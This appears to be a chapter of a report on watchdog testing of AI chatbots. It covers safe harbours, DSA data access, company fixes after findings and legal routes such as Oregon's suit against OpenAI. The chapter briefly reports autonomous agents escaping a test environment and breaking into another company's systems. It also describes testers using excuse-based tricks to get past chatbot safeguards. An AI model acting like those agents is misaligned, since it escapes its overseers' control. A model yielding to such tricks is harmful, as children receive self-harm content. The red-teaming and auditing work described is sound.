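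Expensive equipment isn't always necessary. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors for its study of speech recognition. It makes sense for most charities to work with a specialist who handles the logs and the model, while the charity decides what to ask and what counts as a good answer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend teams that combine technical auditors with experts from civil society. They would have audits cover false medical information, emotional dependence and self-harm, which charities know more about than most engineers do.

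### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Watchdogs can break a company's rules even at the lowest level of access. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to give accurate information at sign-up and forbid them to bypass safeguards or extract answers automatically. A researcher who registers as an invented 13-year-old, or tries to get ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards, may therefore break the terms. Companies have legitimate reasons for such rules, such as stopping fraudsters and competitors who copy a model, but a company can also enforce them against someone who has embarrassed it.

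The usual penalty is losing the account. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. A suspension can end a long test, because a new account has none of the old one's history. Some companies have also sued researchers, as a later chapter describes.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts if they report what they find responsibly. The promise not to close accounts is harder to keep, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, and give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

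Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. Several had already promised not to sue people who looked for security holes, and OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise covering good-faith AI research, but its clients don't have to adopt it. Researchers still have much weaker protection against losing their accounts than against being sued.

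Brundage and colleagues want governments to create narrow safe harbours for testers who follow good practice. The condition is sensible, since a tester who publishes a working method for making a poison shouldn't be protected just for calling it research. Testers who use personas and groups that collect answers automatically need this protection most, while a charity that types ordinary questions under its own name needs little.

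### The right to data under the DSA

The DSA gives trusted flaggers priority and also gives some researchers a legal right to data, so they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to public health, elections, fundamental rights and children.

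Nonprofits can ask for data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and share counts. They don't have to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds the research, keep the data secure and show that they need it.

The rules for internal data are stricter. An applicant must be affiliated with a research organisation, meaning a university, research institute or other body whose main purpose is research or teaching that involves research. Under the law's preamble, this can include civil-society organisations that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A group with its own research institute might qualify, but a patients' helpline would normally need an academic partner.

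A request for internal data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, describing the data, the reason for needing them and the plan for protecting them.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether the applicant and the project qualify. For many large American companies, that country is Ireland. The regulator has 80 working days.
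3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides how access will work. It may require the researcher to use a secure environment instead of receiving a copy.

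Researchers must make their results freely available to the public. A company can dispute a request, but the regulator decides, so researchers do not have to negotiate with the company for permission.

This route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, so the first decisions weren't due until about late February 2026. Disputes over public data began earlier. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, sued X for refusing to give it data about the German election of February 2025. It won an injunction less than three weeks before the vote, which left little time for research. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers.

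Article 40 was written for social media and search, but it can apply to AI inside those services. The Commission has designated Google Search, so an Irish liver charity with a university partner could ask how often an AI Overview appeared for questions about liver tests. Google might object that it doesn't keep the data in that form. A separate chatbot is covered only after the Commission designates it or part of it, however many users it has. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold for designation.

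### Authorised testing in the UK

In the UK, testing whether an image generator will produce indecent images of children can be a crime, even when the company agrees to the test. It is illegal to make or possess such an image, including a realistic one generated by AI, so a tester may commit an offence if the generator produces one. Developers therefore couldn't test for this fault before release without legal risk, and hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had to wait until offenders had made the images.

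In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out these tests under strict conditions. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring together experts to work out how testers should store the material and how to protect the people who have to look at it.

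The bill makes a test legal only once ministers have made regulations under it and the tester has met their terms. Anyone without an authorisation remains subject to the ordinary criminal law, however good their motives.

Authorisation also doesn't give a charity access to a company's model. The charity could test a model that anyone can download, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a private system or an unreleased version. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that developers should have a duty to test. It has a good case, since a company that expects bad results has little reason to test voluntarily.

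### Access and the freedom to publish

The more access a company gives an outsider, the more control it usually wants over what the outsider publishes. Some of that control is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as how it trains its models. The company therefore prefers to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

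An investigation in August 2026 showed how restrictive these arrangements can be. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They learned things that nobody could have discovered from outside, but readers couldn't judge what was missing.

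The following month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They and the evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

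A company's secrets may also be the evidence a reader needs. For instance, details of how a filter works could help a competitor or an attacker, but they could also explain why the filter failed to detect that a teenager was suicidal. One person told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic has since given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the six team members have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are considerably better than those of the August investigation, but some pressure remains because METR still depends on Anthropic for access to the next model.

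OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, described in an earlier chapter, are more limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), written before Apollo became one of the four, warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

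The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside watchdog, could publish whatever it liked about ChatGPT, but it couldn't find out how many real teenagers had needed an alert that was never sent. A charity that signed a secrecy agreement to get that number might then be unable to share it with parents. That could leave the charity worse off if its influence comes mainly from publicity.

Before accepting access, a group should settle in writing what it may publish, who decides on redactions and what happens if it and the company disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If some details must stay secret, the public could get a shorter report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one.

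They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A watchdog can do a simpler version of this by asking the company for one anonymous total, such as the number of alerts sent to parents last month, and publishing the request beside the answer or refusal. The total would reveal nothing about any one teenager, so privacy would be a poor excuse for withholding it.

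## What companies change after a finding

A company that receives a report of a harmful answer has to check whether the fault is real, judge how serious it is, choose a fix and decide what to tell the public. Outsiders usually see only the end of this process, but they can learn more by testing the product again. The best evidence from such tests suggests that public findings change products, though often more narrowly than a company's announcement implies.

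### Inside the company

Company staff first try to reproduce the fault. Repeating the conversation many times may not be enough, because the result can depend on the model version, the age on the account and what the user said earlier. If the company has updated the model since the report, an engineer may be testing a different version from the one the watchdog group used, and may close the case in the honest belief that there is no fault.

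Staff then have to judge how severe the problem is from how bad the outcome could be, how many users will probably encounter it, and how much effort it takes to get the harmful answer. It's easy to give the last factor too much weight. A company may treat a harmful answer as less serious because it appears only after a tester claims to be preparing a school presentation, but a teenager can quickly learn that trick from a friend.

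The quickest fixes tend to be the narrowest.

| Fix | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block particular requests | Google stopped showing AI Overviews for two phrasings of the liver question | Other wordings get through |
| Change the model's standing instructions | OpenAI's first response to the flattering version of GPT-4o | The model may not follow them consistently |
| Retrain the model or restore an older one | OpenAI's second response to the same fault | Slower, and other answers may get worse |
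| Restrict a feature | X limited Grok's image creation to paying users | Paying users can still misuse it |
| Cut off a business customer | OpenAI suspended the maker of an AI teddy bear | The customer can switch to another model |
| Withdraw the product | The toymaker stopped selling the bear | The protection ends when sales resume |

OpenAI's account of the flattering update shows how a company can combine two of these changes. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday because it could do so quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Companies rarely publish such detailed accounts, and no watchdog had reported this fault. In the recent cases below, the companies announced their decisions but said almost nothing about how they had investigated. They have some reasons for silence, since an explanation may help people get around a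 new filter, and lawyers may worry that an admission will be used in court.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group behind "Killer Apps", tested how OpenAI handles an ordinary user's report. In September 2025, its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks. It arrived on the seventh day, didn't identify which report it was about and offered no next step.

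That is a poor response to reports about suicide from a child's account. However, CCDH could count only replies, and OpenAI may have acted on reports it never answered. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so staff may also have treated them as a single complaint. The researchers would have learned more by repeating the two conversations a month later to see whether the answers had changed.

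### Four possible outcomes

To outsiders, a company's response can look like one of four things. It may be a lasting fix, which still works months later when someone tries new wordings. It may be a patch that stops only the cases the watchdog or the press described. It may be a promise without evidence, where the company says the product has improved but offers no test to support this. Meta's reply to "Killer Apps" that it had taken steps to fix the problem is an example. Or the company may dispute the finding by rejecting the test or what the watchdog concluded from it.

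A company can dispute a finding and still change something because of it, as OpenAI did with its help page on parental alerts. A patch can also be useful because it protects some people immediately. It becomes a problem only when the company treats it as all that needs to be done.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-designed study of whether findings change products is from 2019 and concerns an older kind of AI, commercial face-analysis software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It followed up on *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about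 the results before publishing them and naming the companies.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, re-audit | Everyone, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
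| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their errors fell most for the group that the audit had found they served worst. A general improvement in the technology would not obviously have followed that pattern. It also would not explain why Amazon, which had ample money and engineers, still did about as badly as Face++ and IBM had in the first audit.

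The comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvements. Nobody had run this test on Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, and the comparison covered only five companies. IBM's narrow lead over Kairos could also be due to chance, because the photographs included only about 270 darker-skinned women. Even so, the timing and pattern of the improvements make it likely that the audit at least sped them up.

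The re-audit also checked IBM's own account of its product. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected far fewer mistakes than the researchers found.

Amazon disputed its result, arguing that the researchers hadn't used its latest version and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, but it then updated the product anyway. *Saving Face* (2020), a later study by Raji, Buolamwini and others, tested gender classification on photographs of celebrities. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.50 percentage points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.10 for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had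 covered. Amazon's figure can't be compared directly with its earlier 31.4% because the photographs were different, but the companies that researchers had named again did much better than one they hadn't.

*Saving Face* also concludes that public audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test. If so, Amazon's improvement could last for years but be limited to those tasks. The problem is worse for chatbots because a face-analysis product has a few tasks with known right answers, whereas a chatbot can fail in so many ways that a watchdog will never test most of them.

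### The teddy bear

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One of the toys, a teddy bear called Kumma made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model. It told researchers where to find knives and how to light matches. When they mentioned "kink", it discussed sexual practices in detail and asked about their own preferences. PIRG conceded that a child would be unlikely to bring up that subject or to ask follow-up questions as an adult would. It is easier to imagine a child asking about knives and matches.

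PIRG's report is dated 13 November, and by the next day OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the suspension to reporters the following week. FoloToy also stopped selling the bear. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed this but called it "far from a systemic fix", because shops still sold plenty of other AI toys under almost no regulation.

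FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear was back on sale within about two weeks. The news agency AFP found it for sale again by 28 November, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore-based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). FoloToy claimed to have strengthened its protections for children, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*. It wasn't clear which company's AI the bear now used. AFP learned from FoloToy's website that it used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, but Futurism reported that OpenAI's models seemed to have returned to the bear, and neither company answered Futurism's questions.

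As far as this evidence shows, FoloToy's claim was an unsupported promise. AFP had established that people could buy the bear, but not how it would answer a six-year-old. For a parent to know that, someone would have to test the new version by repeating PIRG's conversations, some of which had lasted up to an hour.

OpenAI's suspension of the toymaker gives other toymakers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the model any better at talking to children. The suspended toymaker can also move to a supplier with looser rules.

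### Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned at the time. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Demand rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

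On 8 January (9 January according to Engadget), X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to users who paid for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* observed that the change simply made image creation a premium feature. About five days later, X said nobody would be able to ask Grok's account for images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing.

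The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and CCDH published separate estimates of the damage on 22 January.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
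| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both used AI to sort the images. The estimates are compatible, since CCDH counted more kinds of image over a slightly longer period. CCDH based its total on 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. It also found 101 sexualised images of children and used them to estimate a total of about 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

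Outsiders can seldom measure prevalence like this. They could do it here because Grok published its images, whereas ChatGPT's answers to teenagers stay private.

Both restrictions came before the counts, so the counts can't have caused them. Pressure had come from the people in the photographs, governments that opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia, which announced temporary bans. Outside findings may also have played a part, since researchers had warned early on that some of the images appeared to show children, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The later estimates mattered more as a record of what had happened. Two American states have since sued Musk's companies over the images.

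X's second restriction looks like a patch for the published examples. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction also applied only to Grok's account on X, so people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's own app and on its website. It did reduce the most public part of the harm, which helped women whose altered pictures would otherwise have appeared under their own posts. But a count of posts on X could no longer show whether people had stopped making the images or had moved to the app.

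Some of the earlier images also stayed up. CCDH checked on 15 January and found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. A company that changes what its model will produce has to separately remove what the model has already produced. Outsiders may also struggle to check whether it has done so. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the network.

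### ChatGPT and the same watchdog, a year apart

CCDH has tested ChatGPT several times, which should make it easier to see whether OpenAI has improved it. *Fake friend*, published on 6 August 2025, reported that 53% of GPT-4o's responses were harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, according to Value the Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*. This was a fairly modest promise, but OpenAI gave no evidence to support it.

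OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, too soon for it to be a response. The new model used "safe completion", an approach designed to give safe answers to risky questions that its predecessor would have refused. In October CCDH reported that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o and that the new approach worked less well than refusals had, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). If CCDH was right, a change OpenAI intended to improve safety made this problem worse.

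CCDH followed with "Safety Not Found" in November 2026. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when it used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for an invented 13-year-old. In almost all cases, it failed to notify parents.

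The figures of 53% harmful in the first test and 41% in the second don't establish that ChatGPT improved. CCDH's announcement of the second test omits the number of responses, the model and the scoring rules. The tests also covered different subjects, since "Safety Not Found" included parental notifications and behaviour that might make a child emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The tricks are an even bigger obstacle. CCDH's researchers already used the "presentation" excuse in 2025, and the group says the method of "Fake Friend" is similar to that of its test of OpenAI's reporting form. So the 53% may include answers that they got by making excuses. ChatGPT seems to have become safer if the 53% is compared with the 41%, but much less safe if it is compared with the 82%. CCDH could settle this by sending the prompts from "Fake Friend" to the current ChatGPT and scoring the answers by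 the original rules.

The finding about parents is more persuasive because the Youth AI Safety Institute had reported something similar a few weeks earlier. But the finding may have the same weakness, because the announcement doesn't mention how long CCDH waited after linking the accounts.

The group seems to have changed its name from the Center for Countering Digital Hate to the Center for Countering Digital Harm in autumn 2026. Its website still used the old name in September, in *We will not be silenced* (2026), and Newsroom America used it on 6 October. The new name appears in the November release on "Safety Not Found" and in another release in Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026).

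### Why the same group should test again

Journalists did much of the follow-up in these cases. The Guardian tried other wordings of the liver question, The New York Times described the images Grok would still generate, and AFP noticed that the bear was back on sale. Such checks can reveal within days that a fix is only partial, but measuring how much a failure rate has changed requires repeating the original test.

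Another organisation's test isn't a good substitute for repeating the original one. The Times and CCDH looked at images from the same account over nearly the same days, but the Times arrived at 41% and CCDH at 65%, largely because they were counting different things. If CCDH had measured before a restriction and the Times after it, readers would have seen a large improvement where there was none. The group that found the fault has the prompts, the invented users and the scoring rules, so it can keep them the same when it retests.

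A watchdog group also has reasons not to retest a product. A second test may cost as much as the first, and a finding that nothing has changed makes a weak headline. News of an improvement may be even less welcome to a group campaigning for a new law. The old model may no longer be available, so researchers can't test anything they forgot the first time. Some companies also create difficulties for people who collect data about them.

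A group that intends to retest a product should plan for that in the first test. The most useful precaution is to keep some prompts secret. For example, a watchdog might write 200 prompts of similar difficulty, publish 100 and hold back the rest, and find that a chatbot fails on 40% of each set. After the company announces a fix, the watchdog runs both sets again.

| | Before | After a patch | After a lasting fix |
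|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published prompts | 40% | 4% | 5% |
| 100 secret prompts | 40% | 36% | 7% |

The patch fixed the examples the company could read and very little else. The fall from 40% to 36% on the secret prompts could easily be chance. A watchdog that had published all its prompts would have seen only the top row and credited the company with fixing the problem. A company can find the secret prompts in its own logs once the watchdog has sent them, so the watchdog has to write new ones from time to time.

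The watchdog should also test a competitor that it hasn't criticised, both times. If the competitor's failure rate falls from 40% to 20% over the same period, about half of the first company's improvement may have happened without any public criticism. This would also provide the first measurement that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which answers come from the second test, because a group that has spent a year calling a product dangerous may otherwise be slow to notice that it has improved.

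## How findings reach regulators and courts

If a watchdog retests a product, finds the same fault and gets no answer from the company, it can take its evidence to an authority with the power to demand documents, order changes or seek a penalty. The table compares four ways to do this in the EU, Britain and the United States.

| Route | Who may use it | Evidence needed | What the authority must do |
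|---|---|---|---|
| DSA complaint | A user in the EU, or a nonprofit acting for one | Reasons to think the service broke the DSA | Assess the complaint and, where appropriate, pass it to the regulator where the company has its EU base |
| EU AI Act complaint | Any person or organisation | Reasons to think someone broke the Act | Take the complaint into account in its supervision |
| UK super-complaint | An independent expert group that meets set criteria | Current, objective evidence of significant harm or risk | Publish a response, normally within about four months |
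| Complaint to a US state attorney general | Anyone | No fixed standard | Nothing, though it may investigate and sue |

None of these authorities has to side with the watchdog, and only Ofcom, the British communications regulator, must publish an answer. A complaint is useful mainly because it gives officials a reason to investigate and an idea of where to look.

### Yearly risk assessments in the EU

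The DSA also obliges the largest services to look for harms themselves. A service that the European Commission has designated as very large must assess its systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections, at least once a year. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It then has to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. Only the Commission can enforce these duties.

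Civil society has a fairly weak role in this process. Under the law's preamble, companies should involve affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations where appropriate, for instance through surveys or round tables. But the binding articles only require a company to report any consultations it held. A company that consulted nobody would look careless, but the Commission would struggle to fine it for that alone.

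Outsiders can still compare the published reports with what happened on the service. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle did this for X in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). None of the three yearly reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk, although Grok was built into the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

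The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, four days after The New York Times and CCDH published their counts of Grok's images. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. The counts gave officials an idea of the scale, but they probably didn't prompt the investigation, because several governments were already asking questions. Ten months later, the Commission hadn't reached a decision. French prosecutors and Ireland's data-protection regulator have also opened investigations.

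### Does the DSA cover chatbots?

Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, including the risk assessment. From then on, researchers can use the DSA's data access rules to study ChatGPT.

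It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision was based on 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no web search. ChatGPT may search the web when a teenager asks for a local crisis line, but may not when a teenager confides in it for an hour. Child-safety groups have mostly tested the second kind of conversation.

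The DSA requires a company to assess its "related systems" as well as the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a related system. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows this reading, since it describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service and mentions powers to examine any related system. This broader reading makes more sense for users, who type into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches the web.

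The Grok case raises almost the same question. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ordinary conversations out of its first report.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, gives a broader right to complain. Since 2 August 2026, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant supervisory authority, even if they are not a user or a victim. The European Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots made by the same company as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

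A watchdog may have trouble finding a rule that the chatbot has broken. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect in early December 2026. A group that got such an image from an app could now complain, but giving a wrong range for a liver test breaks none of these rules. EU lawmakers have postponed the stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest, and those duties wouldn't cover most chatbot answers anyway.

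Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act expressly allows businesses that build on a model to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but doesn't mention charities. A charity can still write to the office or to the panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the office to a serious risk.

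A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For the most advanced models, the code normally requires testing by independent evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. Signatories also promise to give some outside researchers free access to these models after release, and not to retaliate against them if they follow the reporting rules.

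However, the code concentrates on four dangers: serious cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those subjects suit an organisation like METR, but the invented epilepsy charity from earlier chapters would have little to contribute, because its evidence is about missed tablets.

AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, argues in *From 'Googling' to 'Asking ChatGPT'* that AI search falls between two European laws, because the Digital Services Act focuses on what users post and the AI Act on checking products before release. The group still saw a gap after ChatGPT's designation, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

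### Super-complaints in Britain

Since 31 December 2025, expert groups have been able to make super-complaints to Ofcom under the Online Safety Act. A group must represent users or the public, be independent of companies the Act regulates and have a record of contributing to public debate about online safety. It can complain about a feature or a company's general conduct, so it doesn't need to identify a specific illegal post. Ofcom can take 30 days to decide whether the complaint qualifies, and then normally has 90 days to respond.

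The procedure is mainly for problems that several services share. Ofcom accepts a complaint about a single company only if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. A comparison of ten chatbots, such as "Killer Apps", would therefore be easier to submit than a test of ChatGPT alone.

But the Act covers only chatbots that search the web, let users share content with each other or can produce pornography. Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026, then explained that this limit prevented it from investigating how the stand-alone Grok service created illegal images. In February the government promised to extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots, though advice that is dangerous but legal would need other rules.

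### From a test to a lawsuit

American states can sue AI companies under existing consumer-protection laws, which prohibit deceiving customers. In December 2024 guidance for businesses, Ellen Rosenblum, then Oregon's attorney general, warned that her state's law applied to AI. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can demand documents from a company. Watchdogs have no formal role in this process, but they can send their findings to officials, who can also learn of them from the news.

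On 17 November 2026, Rosenblum's successor, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the 53-page complaint accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it lacked adequate safeguards. Rayfield said that no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit. A state accusing a company of deception has to prove that the company's claims were misleading, so it can use conversations with fictional child users as evidence. A family suing over a child's death would have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death.

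CCDH says "Fake friend", its 2025 test of ChatGPT, is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America. This is plausible given the state's own announcement. In *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice cites "multiple studies" to support its claim that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, and even writes suicide notes. CCDH has tested ChatGPT on all of these subjects. The announcement also refers to young people's deaths, so the research is one part of a larger case.

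A case like this has several parts, and outside tests help more with some than with others.

| What the state tries to show | What outside tests can add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company promised safety | Very little | Advertisements, help pages and public statements |
| The promise was misleading | Conversations in which a safeguard failed | Evidence that customers had the same version and settings |
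| The company knew, or should have known | A dated public report, or one sent to the company | Internal warnings and test results |
| Many people were affected | Very little, unless the product's output is public | Usage records |

"Fake friend" came out a year before ChatGPT for Teens, so it can't show that the teen version fails, but it can show that OpenAI had a public warning 15 months before Oregon sued. CCDH's newer test, "Safety Not Found", does cover alerts to parents, but the group announced it six days after Oregon filed its complaint.

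Oregon also alleges that the teen version failed to alert parents when children raised suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute had reported a similar failure in October. If the state relies on the institute's test, OpenAI will presumably repeat its objection that the accounts had been linked too recently. Oregon could avoid that argument by running its own test on accounts linked for longer and demanding the alert system's records.

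Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits over Grok on 23 November, also under consumer-protection law. Virginia accuses Musk's companies of removing "industry-standard safeguards" and marketing a "spicy mode" to attract users (complaint quoted in Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Oregon Attorney General Rayfield similarly claims that the companies knowingly designed a product without obviously necessary protections (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*, 2026).

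CCDH says that Virginia is using its research too. Its count of images is useful against the defence offered by SpaceXSI, the Musk company responsible for Grok, which blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly. Millions of images are hard to attribute to a few bad actors, and some of those showing children stayed on X after the first restriction. The count can't show what the companies' engineers knew or which safeguards they removed. The states may also need X's records to show how many of their residents were affected, because CCDH's sample wasn't limited to Virginia or Oregon.

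### How the Commission used outside evidence in 2026

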